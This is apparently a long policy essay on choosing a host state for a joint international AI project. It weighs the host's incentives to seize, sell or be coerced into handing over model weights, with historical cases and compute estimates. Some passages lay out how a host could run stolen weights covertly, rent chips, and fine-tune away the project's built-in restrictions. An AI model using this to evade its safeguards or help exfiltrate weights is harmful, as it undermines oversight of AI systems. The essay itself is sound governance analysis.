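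U is not quite zero, because Kazakhstan can make fuel for other countries' reactors. China already buys both finished fuel and raw uranium from it, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakh Uranium for Asia* (2026). But if Kazakhstan stole the bank's stock, it would have only one reactor's worth to sell. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, reports that donors gave about $124 million, plus €24.4 million from the European Union, to set up the bank and buy the uranium. The largest contributions were $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and $49 million from the US government. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and help in kind. Even if the stock were worth the whole sum, Kazakhstan would gain too little from stealing it to justify wrecking its uranium industry.

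L is large because of that industry. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Uranium Advantage Is Difficult to Replicate* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan supplies about two-fifths of the world's mined uranium to customers in Asia, Europe and the Americas. Those customers would have good reason to stop trusting Kazakhstan if it stole uranium from the IAEA. But they could not easily replace that much supply, so they might forgive Kazakhstan sooner than they would forgive a smaller producer.

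A state with centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would probably pay more for stolen low-enriched uranium than a power company would, because much of the work of reaching weapons grade has already been done. Russia and China, the two great powers next door, would be the easiest customers to reach, but both enrich their own uranium and have no need for a stolen reactor load.

The legal arrangements mainly affect q and L. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, while Kazakhstan operates the store under its own safety and security laws, which must also meet the agency's standards (AsiaNews, 2015). IAEA inspectors check the material under the same agreements that cover the rest of Kazakhstan's nuclear industry. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* describes three documents: the host agreement, a technical agreement with the energy ministry and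 a contract with the Ulba plant. Representatives of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council attended the signing, so breaking the agreement would embarrass the Kazakh government in front of those five nuclear powers.

Kazakhstan is also landlocked, so the IAEA had to arrange routes through its neighbours. The IAEA says its board approved a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, on the same day as the host agreement. China signed its own in April 2017, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Times of Central Asia also reports separate transport contracts with a Kazakh rail company and a Russian nuclear supplier. These routes make it harder for the host to sell the uranium secretly, but they also let Russia and China delay deliveries to a country that needs fuel.

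Kazakhstan has left the uranium in place since 2019. This is fairly weak evidence for the argument, because hardly any government would have been tempted to take it.

The temptation to steal the uranium could also grow. In November 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that Kazakhstan wanted a strategic uranium reserve large enough to supply its planned power stations for more than 100 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026). Once those stations are running, the enriched uranium in Oskemen will be more useful to Kazakhstan, especially in a supply crisis. But Kazakhstan could apply to the IAEA for some of it, like any other member, so it would gain less by stealing it.

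### When the deposit is worth more

A recent proposal would have Kazakhstan store much more dangerous uranium. Before the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said Kazakhstan was willing to take the stockpile if the United States and Iran reached a deal.

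RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* describes the debate that followed, little of which concerned whether Kazakhstan would use the uranium. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group argued that Iran would want a custodian it could trust to return the material if Washington broke the deal, and that only Russia and China met that condition. President Trump had already said he would not be comfortable with either. Iran refused to send the uranium to the United States.

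Vaez's objection shows a gap in the case for a weak host. Iran wanted a custodian that would return the uranium even if the United States objected, but a country too weak to exploit a deposit may also be too weak to defy the United States. Members of a joint AI project could likewise worry that the host would comply if a great power told it to lock some of them out.

### The Bank for International Settlements

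Gold is a harder test than reactor fuel, because a small state can spend it as easily as a large one. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a bank for central banks. Governments created it in January 1930 to manage the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. Its authorised capital was 500 million Swiss francs, equal to about 145 tonnes of gold. Its *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* records that the bank traded and moved gold for central banks from the beginning.

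The founders reached Basel largely by elimination. Britain wanted London, but "the Latins", as Time's *Foreign News* called them, were violently opposed. According to The Spectator's *The International Bank* (1929), German objections had ruled out Brussels, so the bank "had to be" in a Swiss town. The magazine says Geneva was also unsuitable, for a "very good reason" that it does not give, and praises Basel's railway connections. In Project Syndicate's *Can Global Banking Rules Survive in a Fractured World?*, Howard Davies, a former British financial regulator, attributes the choice mainly to the railways. Swiss neutrality presumably made the town easier to accept, much as it later helped Geneva win CERN, but these accounts do not suggest that anyone chose Switzerland because it could not exploit the bank.

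The founders of the Bank for International Settlements relied on law. In the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), Switzerland promised Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, Britain and Japan that it would grant the bank a charter with the force of law and would not repeal or change it without their agreement. The first three were Switzerland's larger neighbours.

The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) protects the bank's property and all deposits entrusted to it from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation "in time of peace and in time of war". It also bars Switzerland from restricting the bank's imports or exports of gold. The bank's statutes override any present or future Swiss law that conflicts with them, and an international tribunal settles disputes between the bank and the Swiss government about the charter.

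A treaty cannot physically stop the police from entering a vault, but it can give a government more to lose by sending them. A Swiss government that seized the gold would have broken its word to six countries at once and damaged the reputation that Swiss banks depend on. Because the gold was worth a lot to Switzerland (U), the loss from seizing it (L) had to be even greater.

Switzerland does not appear to have taken the assets of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), even during the Second World War. The BIS's own account of that period includes several embarrassing episodes but no Swiss seizure. This is better evidence than the fuel bank that a small host will leave a useful deposit alone when it has enough to lose.

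But much of the gold was never within Switzerland's reach, because the BIS held it in accounts abroad. Between June 1938 and June 1940, the bank helped ship more than 140 tonnes from Europe to New York, mostly for European central banks. In May 1940 the bank itself moved from Basel to a hotel in Château-d'Oex, further from the German border, and stayed until October. With war approaching, the owners of the gold evidently thought a distant great power was a safer custodian than any in Europe.

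The host played no part in the bank's most notorious loss. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak National Bank ordered the BIS to move part of its gold, held at the Bank of England in London, to an account of the Reichsbank, the German central bank. The BIS complied, and it later emerged that the Czechoslovak officials had given the order under duress.

The Swiss pledge was useless here because the gold had not been seized; its apparent owner had asked for a transfer. Even if the gold had been in Basel, the charter would have barred Switzerland from restricting its export. Giving members immunity from the host makes it harder for the host to protect one member from another. A joint AI project would therefore need a way to refuse an order that looks valid but comes from officials under threat.

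### Marginal gain

The United States was a reasonable place to send gold in 1940 partly because it already had so much that another 140 tonnes would hardly have changed its position. It would be just as unlikely to steal the uranium in Oskemen, since it has its own reserve of low-enriched uranium.

U therefore depends on marginal gain, which is what taking the asset would give a state that it did not already have. This gain may be low for a small state because it can't use the asset, or for a great power because it already has something just as good. The state with the most to gain is usually in between, with the industry to use the asset but no equivalent of its own.

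The table extends the invented example to all three. Detection is certain in every row, so the host compares U + P with L. The great power's L is only 15 because other states would find a great power harder to punish.

| Host of the shared plant | U | P | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state that lives on trust | 2 | 1 | 30 | Leaves it alone |
| Industrial state without such a plant | 40 | 1 | 30 | Seizes |
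| Great power with equally good plants | 5 | 1 | 15 | Leaves it alone |
| Small state, once the shared plant is far better than any other | 3 | 1 | 30 | Leaves it alone |
| Great power, once the shared plant is far better than any other | 40 | 1 | 15 | Seizes |

The last two rows give the best reason to prefer the small state. It is restrained because it lacks everything around the plant, and a technical breakthrough inside the plant would do little to change that. The great power behaves well only while the shared plant is no better than its own. If the project succeeds, its marginal gain jumps and it has less to fear from punishment.

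A great power might seize even a plant identical to its own, to deny it to rivals. The benefit comes from exclusive control, so this is a reason to seize the plant openly, not to copy it covertly.

### Choosing a host by marginal gain

These distinctions make American hosting look better in some circumstances than in others. American companies already build most of the leading AI models. If a joint project merely kept pace with them, the United States would gain little by taking it over, and Belfield's plan to put the clusters there would be less risky than it first appears. MacAskill worries about a later point, when the project has built AGI and nobody else has. The United States would then have much more to gain from a takeover, so the original reason for trusting it as host would no longer apply.

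The MAGIC proposal would have this problem from the start. It would ban large training runs elsewhere, so every country with enough chips, including the United States and China, would have a large marginal gain.

For the same reason, a medium-sized technological power could be the worst choice, even though it might seem a sensible compromise between a superpower and a country with no AI industry. If it had large data centres, skilled developers and no frontier model of its own, it would have the means and the motive to take the project's model. A strong AI industry also counts against a small state such as Singapore on this measure, although it would help to run the site.

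Members can lower the host's marginal gain by giving it legitimate access to the results, as Fischer and Wenger's open research hub would do. This works less well for a project that needs to keep its most capable models from most people, including most officials of the host government. Members would also have to reassess the host as its economy changed, since a country that couldn't use the asset when it signed the agreement might be able to ten years later.

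Permanent neutrality affects the inequality mostly by raising L, because a state that both sides have trusted for generations has more to lose from a betrayal than one they already suspect. This protection still depends on q, since the host loses its reputation only if someone discovers the betrayal.

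## Could a small state use stolen model weights by itself?

A small host could do far more with stolen model weights than with a stolen enrichment plant. Switzerland already has enough chips to run hundreds of copies of a frontier-sized model, and it routinely runs foreign models much larger than any it has trained. A small state's gain from using the stolen asset itself (U) would therefore be limited but well above zero.

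### Why running a model takes less hardware than training it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition for every weight the model activates. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token, because the chips also have to calculate how to adjust the weights. But training takes so much computing mainly because of the number of tokens. Training a model on 20 trillion tokens, for example, takes about as much arithmetic as the finished model would need to write 60 trillion. Writing that much text for a single user at 30 tokens a second would take about 63,000 years.

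The developer also wants to finish training within months, so tens of thousands of chips have to work in step and constantly exchange results. Copies of a finished model don't have to communicate with each other. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), describes inference as mostly independent jobs that do not strictly require a supercomputer.

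Inference needs a lot of fast memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, explains that the chips have to read the weights from memory again at each step of generating text. One reading can serve many users at once, so a company doesn't need a separate copy of the model for each customer, but every copy needs enough chips to hold all the weights.

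### How many copies could Switzerland run?

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Grace-Hopper chips with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, according to CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*. The weights alone need 11 of these chips, since 1,000 divided by 96 is 10.4.

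The chips also need working memory for the text each user supplies. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* gives 16 chips of a similar type as the smallest practical set-up for Kimi K2, a Chinese model of this size. At 16 chips per copy, Alps could hold 672 copies.

How much work those copies could do depends on the users. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and call on other programs, are the most demanding. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, some of them 200 turns long, and counts how many agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. The first model tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion weights. NVIDIA reports that one of its H200 chips can support 1.4 agents at 30 tokens a second. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the chips in Alps, so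 the whole machine might run about 15,000 agents, or 22 per copy.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, more than each chip in Alps, so the Alps chips would probably support fewer agents each. But the model in the example is smaller than DeepSeek's, and Artificial Analysis warns that its H200 set-up, built without the manufacturer's help, may have had room to improve.

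An agent that wrote 30 tokens a second without pausing would produce 2.6 million a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each use around 1 million output tokens a day. At that rate, 15,000 agents could supply at most about 39,000 people. This would be plenty for an intelligence service, a weapons laboratory and several ministries, but far too little for a national economy.

Small size limits a state least in uses where one success is enough, because the number of agents it runs hardly matters. If a few hundred agents found a serious flaw in software that foreign banks use, the host would not need to find it again. The same is true of a new drug or a better weapon design.

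### Using the copy in secret

The figure of 15,000 agents assumes that the government takes over all of Alps, which already has many users. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* says that the Swiss AI Initiative, a programme with more than 800 researchers, has over 20 million chip-hours a year on the machine, about a fifth of its capacity. Weather forecasters use it too, and if all these users suddenly lost access, some would ask why.

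A government that wanted to hide the theft would have to start with fewer chips. Conciatore and colleagues report that CSCS has set aside about a dozen of Alps's 2,688 four-chip nodes for inference and similar services. Those 48 chips could hold three copies of the trillion-weight model and run perhaps 67 agents. A tenth of the machine could run about 1,500. The government could also buy a separate machine for its security services, which would attract less attention than closing a public one.

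### Bigger models, newer chips and rented machines

Frontier models may well have more than a trillion weights. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, and uses Kimi K3 as a stand-in for them. The set-up instructions in NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* call for 32 H200 chips. About 48 of Alps's chips would provide the same amount of memory.

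Storing the weights less precisely reduces the number of chips needed. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, shows how to run a trillion-weight model on eight chips by storing each weight in half a byte. Eight Alps chips would also be enough, but would leave less room for working memory.

| Model | Chips per copy | Copies on all of Alps |
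|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 8 | 1,344 |
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 16 | 672 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 48 | 224 |
| 10 trillion weights, one byte each | 160 | 67 |

So Switzerland could run dozens of copies even if the model were ten times larger. Each copy would be slower, though, because the chips would have to read more weights for every token.

The age of the chips makes a bigger difference. NVIDIA reports that its newer GB300 supports 57.5 agents per chip in the same test, 41 times as many as the H200. If each chip in Alps were replaced with a GB300, the machine could run about 618,000 agents. Some of the gain comes from better tuning, because NVIDIA submitted the GB300 set-up itself, but a host could still greatly increase U by replacing one machine.

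Older chips can also be hard to use. Quilici and colleagues found that Kimi K3 ran poorly on the generation of chips in Alps, partly because engineers had not yet adapted the software to run such a large model on them. Volunteers and manufacturers soon do this work for a popular public model. A government with a stolen model of an unfamiliar design would have to steal the software as well, or write its own without asking for help.

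Renting more chips would be easy. Infomaniak's *The best open source AI on demand in a sovereign cloud* advertises access to the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 under Swiss and European law, and several American cloud companies also serve Swiss customers. Running a single copy wouldn't be expensive. CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service* lists a July 2026 rate of 2.69 Swiss francs per node-hour, at which a 16-chip copy would cost about 94,000 francs a year, though commercial prices would presumably be higher. Keeping the model secret would be harder, because the provider's staff might notice an unfamiliar model on their machines, and an American company could cut off the service or alert its government.

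All of this concerns a government that takes only the weights file. A government that seized the whole site would also get the project's chips, which would probably be newer and far more numerous than its own. The European Union's planned "AI gigafactories" suggest the possible scale. The Swiss Science Council's *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* says each should have about 100,000 advanced processors. That many GB300s could run almost 6 million agents.

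### What would the host gain over free models?

Small states can already download capable models for free. The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS offers its researchers GLM-5.3, a Chinese model built on one with 744 billion weights. The largest Swiss model on its list, a version of Apertus, has 70 billion. The centre also changes models easily. It withdrew three foreign ones, including Kimi K2.7 Code, on 16 November 2026 and now lists newer models in their place. So its engineers would have relevant experience if they had to run a stolen model.

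A host that stole the project's model would gain only its lead over the best free model. In cyber security, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places the free model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. If the joint project were only level with the leading companies, the host would gain a lead of about half a year in that field, lasting only until free models caught up.

A host would gain much more from stolen weights if the project were far ahead of everyone else. A breakthrough at the shared enrichment plant hardly raised a small host's U, but a host with stolen weights would already have the chips to run them. If the project's next model were much better but no larger, it would run on the same chips, and the host's U could rise almost as fast as the model improved.

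### What a small state would still lack

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is powerful for a public machine, but the country has a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, over a thousand times that of Alps. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about two machines the size of Alps every day.

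The gap in spending is just as wide. Switzerland has spent around 100 million francs on Alps, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so the Swiss sum would have covered little more than a day of that spending.

Other small states could narrow the gap somewhat. Singapore has set aside $1.6 billion in public money for AI, enough to buy about a dozen machines at the price of Alps if it all went on hardware. A foundation and a state investment fund paid for Denmark's AI supercomputer, Gefion. Alexander Ilic, who heads the AI centre at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that Switzerland will probably need 20 to 100 times its present computing power within ten years. A hundred times Alps would be about half of what Broadcom shipped in that one quarter, but it would let a Swiss government use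 a stolen model across much of the economy.

Training a successor would be much harder than running the copy. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. CSCS gives the top speed of Alps as 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The time needed would be

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

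or about 19 months. No training run keeps its chips working at full speed, and at a more realistic 40% it would take four years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so the result would be hopelessly out of date by the time Alps finished.

The host could still adapt the stolen model, for example by training it further on military or scientific data, or by removing the project's built-in restrictions. This usually takes far less computing than training from scratch. CSCS is already exploring a service that would let people without specialist skills adapt models to their own data.

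A shortage of skilled staff would be another constraint. The Swiss Science Council, which advises the government, interviewed 13 Swiss organisations and found that universities had trouble keeping senior AI researchers, many of whom left for industry. Academic computers were often inadequate for their work. The council also reported a view that Switzerland's natural resources were insufficient or too expensive for the largest supercomputers. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that controlling every level of the supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland".

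A stolen model might relieve the shortage of researchers more than any other shortage. If it could do most of the work of an AI engineer, 15,000 agents would be a large addition to a programme of 800 researchers. The agents would still need chips for their experiments, which would leave fewer chips for running agents.

The host would have its best chance against a great power if its opponent didn't have the model. A small state that alone had a much better system for finding software flaws could do serious damage before anyone understood how. Once the opponent had a similar system, the number of agents each side could run would matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the world had 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025. At 57.5 agents per chip, they could run about 86 million agents, more than 5,000 times as many as Alps could. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is American,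 so the stolen weights could be far more useful to the United States than to Switzerland.

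## What would a great power give, or threaten, for a copy?

A great power might pay a small host more for stolen weights than the host could gain by using them, because the great power has far more chips to run them on.

This payment is P in the seizure inequality, U + P > qL. For the enrichment plant, P was only 1 unit, against a possible loss of 30. For a file, P could be the largest term, which is the main objection to trusting a host on the grounds that it is weak.

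### Why a file is easier to sell than a centrifuge hall

A buyer of the weights file could be running the model within days if it had suitable software, whereas the buyer of a centrifuge hall would have to run it in front of the other members' staff, or take apart thousands of delicate machines and rebuild them in another country. The host could also sell the weights file to several buyers, because it would still have the original.

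Secrecy matters most because it lowers q. Even if the members recognised their model in a rival's hands, they would have to work out how the rival got it, and the host could blame hackers or a corrupt engineer. For a covert copy, q is the chance that the members both discover the leak and trace it to the host government. If they had a 40% chance of discovering it and then a 50% chance of tracing it, q would be 20%.

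The payment could still expose the host, since a small treasury can't easily hide tens of billions of dollars. But a great power can reward a host in other ways. According to Swissinfo's *Deal reached to abolish nearly all tariffs on Swiss exports to China* (2026), Switzerland and China agreed in August to phase out Chinese tariffs on 99.8% of Swiss exports. That deal had nothing to do with AI, but a government could use a similar one to reward a host secretly, because both sides would have ordinary reasons to sign it.

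### The range of possible prices

The host wouldn't sell for less than its expected loss minus whatever it gains from using the model itself, which is qL − U. The buyer wouldn't pay more than the copy is worth to it, V. So a bargain is possible whenever

qL − U < V

and the price will fall somewhere between the two. A host with several interested buyers could push the price up towards V. One that relied on the buyer for most of its exports would probably have to settle for much less.

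A buyer that couldn't get the copy could build a similar model, or wait until someone released one for free. V is therefore roughly the value of the time the copy saves.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) estimates how long the wait for a free model would be. As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight model came out in the following month. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

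Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't see in advance. If developers tune their models to the public tests, the longer figure may be more accurate. And as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

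If a joint project's model were only as good as the best companies' models, a copy might save a Chinese buyer about three months. It would save the American government almost no time, because American companies would already have models as good.

The value of a three-month lead depends on what the buyer wants to do with it. Getting an improved battery design three months early is not much use if the factory takes two years to build. In cyber security, a short lead can matter a great deal, and the gap between open-weight and closed models is also wider. Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months, based on scores given in Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between a closed model released in March (157) and one released in April (162). The best closed models scored 171, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

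Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a free model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Because free models can already do this, the buyer of a secret copy would be paying to find flaws that they can't find yet, during the months before defenders can find them too.

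A single copy goes out of date quickly, so a buyer who wanted to keep the lead would need a new one every few months. If each copy carried an independent 20% risk of discovery, the members would have about a two-in-three chance of catching the host by the fifth copy.

### When the project has no competitors

A copy would be worth much more if the project had stopped everyone else from training frontier models, as both MAGIC and MacAskill propose. MacAskill's draft treaty, in the Forethought note, bars members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. He also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If the computing power used in training normally grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a threefold jump equals about eight months of growth and a tenfold jump about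 17 months.

The ban would then lengthen the lead. If the project started three months ahead and improved at the usual pace while everyone else made no progress, it would be 27 months ahead after two years. This is probably too simple, since outsiders could still find better methods for smaller models, and MacAskill wants a monopoly partly so that the project can slow down. But governments could no longer wait for a free equivalent, because nobody would be training one. A government that wanted to catch up would have to break the ban, and the members would probably notice. Secretly obtaining a copy would be faster and would avoid a confrontation with them.

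Each month might also be worth more. MacAskill considers a future in which advanced AI makes the economy double every year. In that future, a country three months ahead of an otherwise identical rival would have an economy about 19% larger.

The project could reduce V by sharing its benefits. Under MacAskill's plan, countries that stay outside but respect the ban would receive cheap, restricted use of the models, a share of the equity and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill hopes this offer will give them less reason to steal the weights. The offer would probably work better for a country that wants economic growth than for one that wants weapons, since the project would presumably restrict military uses first.

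### A small seller and a large one

The following example uses invented figures to compare a small host with a large one. Each month saved is worth $20 billion to the buyer, so a copy is worth $60 billion if the project is three months ahead and $540 billion if it is 27 months ahead. The members have a 20% chance of tracing the leak to the host. If they did, the small host would lose 40% of a year's output and the large host 10%, because the large host depends less on foreign trade. The table leaves out U, the host's own use of the copy, and assumes that the host and the buyer settle on a price halfway between the host's expected loss and the copy's value to the buyer.

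| $ billion | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss if blamed (L) | 400 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss (qL) | 80 | 400 |
| Sale of a copy worth 60 | None | None |
| Price of a copy worth 540 | 310 | 470 |
| Host's gain at that price | 230 | 70 |
| Gain as a share of yearly output | 23% | 0.35% |

Neither host sells a copy when the project is three months ahead, because the copy is worth less than either would lose by selling it, but both sell when the project is 27 months ahead. The small host's gain then equals almost a quarter of its annual output, while the large host's gain is tiny relative to its own. The small host gains more even in dollars, since it has less to lose and the buyer is equally rich in either case.

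Better detection would deter the large host first. If q rose above 27%, its expected loss would exceed $540 billion and no price would benefit both sides. The small host would have a reason to sell even if discovery were certain, because it can lose at most $400 billion. To stop it from selling at the original q of 20%, the members would need the power to inflict a loss of more than $2,700 billion, or 2.7 years of the small host's output. A trade embargo lasting many years might do that, but a buyer that wanted the copy badly enough could offer to make up some of the lost trade.

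The example does not show that the large host is safer. If it could use the model as well as the buyer could, its U would also be $540 billion, more than its expected loss, so it would take a copy without needing a buyer. The small host was supposed to be different because it was too small to use the model, but it can share in the buyer's gain by selling a copy.

### Paying a host not to sell

A great power might also pay to keep a copy away from its rival. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies this kind of bargain, in which every buyer cares who else might get the item. Its main example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received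 large payments from both, including American aid and the cancellation of around $900 million in debts to Russia.

An example with two buyers illustrates their reasoning. Suppose each would gain 10 units from having a weapon and lose 30 if the other had it. A seller could charge one buyer up to 40, which is 10 for the weapon and 30 for keeping it from the other. The seller could earn more by threatening each buyer with a sale to the other. Each would pay up to 30 to prevent that, so the seller could collect up to 60 and keep the weapon.

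On this reasoning, the host of an AI project might do best by staying honest and letting both great powers reward it, but Jehiel and colleagues assume that there is only one item and that the seller can bind itself to the deal. Neither is true of a host with a weights file, which could take 30 from each side and still secretly copy the file for both. The great powers would know this and pay less for its promise. Each might also decide to buy a copy in case the other already had one.

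The threat to sell weights to China works in a similar way. MacAskill lists it as leverage that other democracies could use if the United States tried to build AGI alone. He concedes that many such threats seem unlikely today, but argues that countries would behave very differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He thinks the United States would be giving up fairly little, so the threats might not need to be very credible.

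The democracies in this scenario would first have to build a model worth selling, which MacAskill expects they could do only if AGI took longer to arrive. The host of a joint project would already have such a model on its territory. In a dispute over money or voting rights, it could make the same threat against the project, or leave the threat unspoken and let the other members worry about it.

### Getting a copy by pressure

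A patron, a great power that protects, pays or can pressure the host, might get a copy without paying for it. Suppose that it demands the weights and threatens to restrict the host's exports. If T is what the host would lose by refusing, it gives in when

U + P + T > qL

A threat to take away $100 billion persuades the host as much as an offer of $100 billion, provided the host believes both, but a threat that works costs the patron almost nothing. In the example, nobody bought the weights from the small host when the project was three months ahead, because the copy was worth $60 billion and the host's expected loss was $80 billion. A credible threat to take away more than $80 billion would get the weights for almost nothing.

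Small states are especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018) argue in *The Theory of Shelter* that such states have too little military power, too few diplomats and too small a home market to deal with crises alone, so they seek "shelter" from larger states and international organisations. Shelter may mean military protection, loans, access to a large market, or a steady flow of people and ideas from abroad. In return, the provider may impose conditions that limit what the small state can do.

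Choosing a different protector doesn't necessarily help. Thorhallsson and Bailes (2017), in *Do Small States Need 'Alliance Shelter'?*, identify NATO, the EU, the rest of the United Kingdom and the United States as the possible protectors of an independent Scotland. They conclude that relying on these four would bring different burdens, not necessarily lighter ones. NUS Middle East Institute's *Shelter Theory and Iceland* describes how small states usually give up some political freedom and some control over national resources in return for protection. The most valuable resource on an AI project host's territory would be the weights, which belong to other countries as well.

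A permanently neutral state cannot join military alliances, but it can still depend on foreign markets. Cassidy Levy's *US-Switzerland-Liechtenstein Framework Announced to Lower Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025) notes that the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods from 7 August 2025, one of its highest rates for any country. The White House's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States – Switzerland – Liechtenstein Agreement* (2025) set out new terms in November. The United States would limit the rate to 15% for most goods, and Switzerland intended to remove duties on American industrial products and encourage at least $200 billion of investment in the United States over five years. That sum is about a fifth of Switzerland's annual GDP, although Swiss companies would own what they built.

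The statement also includes plans to strengthen cooperation on American sanctions and export controls. This is notable for a neutral state, because export controls are one of the main tools the United States uses to keep advanced chips from China. The tariff can't explain all of this cooperation, since the two governments had already signed a memorandum on it in May, almost three months before the 39% rate took effect, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The November statement also isn't legally binding. A demand for model weights would go much further, since meeting it would require Switzerland to break its word to every other member of the project.

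Allies that depend on a patron for their defence have even more to lose. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* examines how the United States stopped West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. It argues that to persuade an ally to do without the bomb, a patron may have to threaten to abandon it as well as promise to defend it. The standard view is that the promise can be enough. In a review of the article, Miller (2016) stresses that the threat has to come with an assurance, since an ally that expects to lose its protection anyway has no reason to give in.

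Germany's case differs from a demand for weights because the United States wanted an ally to refrain from building something, and could check for years afterwards whether it had complied. A patron that wanted a copy would need the host to act only once, and would know immediately whether it had.

*Small states shelter diplomacy* argues that careful diplomacy can reduce the disadvantages of depending on a great power, even from a position of weakness. Thorhallsson and Steinsson add that international organisations give large states more to lose by breaking the rules. The other members of a joint project could strengthen the host's position by promising to replace any trade it lost by refusing to hand over a copy. The promise would have to be large, though, and the great power the host depends on might also protect the other members.

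### What could stop the transfer?

A great power inside the project may already have all the access it wants if every member can use the models freely, but most plans restrict their use. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the United States would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members to decrypt the weights. A complete copy would let it act without their agreement. A great power outside the project would have even more to gain from a copy.

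Some buyers would rather steal the weights than negotiate for them. If an attempt cost $5 billion and succeeded one time in four, a stolen copy would cost $20 billion on average, and no sensible buyer would pay the small host's minimum of $80 billion. The members could then lose the weights even if the host was honest. The buyer could also combine theft with a smaller bribe, paying the host only to relax security or ignore a break-in. The host would want much less for that than for a sale, because its complicity would be harder to prove.

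Selling a copy would also put the host's future at risk. It would lose its business as a host if the members found out, and it might lose the buyer's protection, since the buyer would already have what it wanted. The buyer would also have proof of the sale, and could threaten to reveal it unless the host supplied the next version for free. A host that foresaw these risks might refuse even a generous first offer, but a minister who expected to be out of office by then might accept it.

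Getting paid would be difficult too. No court would enforce the contract, so the buyer could keep the weights and refuse to pay. The host could demand cash in advance, or deliver an encrypted file and release the key once the money arrived. Neither method would secure a promise of protection or lower tariffs, which the buyer could break later. Thorhallsson (2018), in *A small state in world politics*, writes that the United States "deserted" Iceland twice, by closing its military base there in 2006 and by refusing financial help in 2008. Trade terms can also change. A year after the Swiss framework, the American trade representative was calling for duties of up to 15% on Swiss imports, according to Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026). The framework allowed that rate, but Swiss exporters still couldn't treat the matter as settled.

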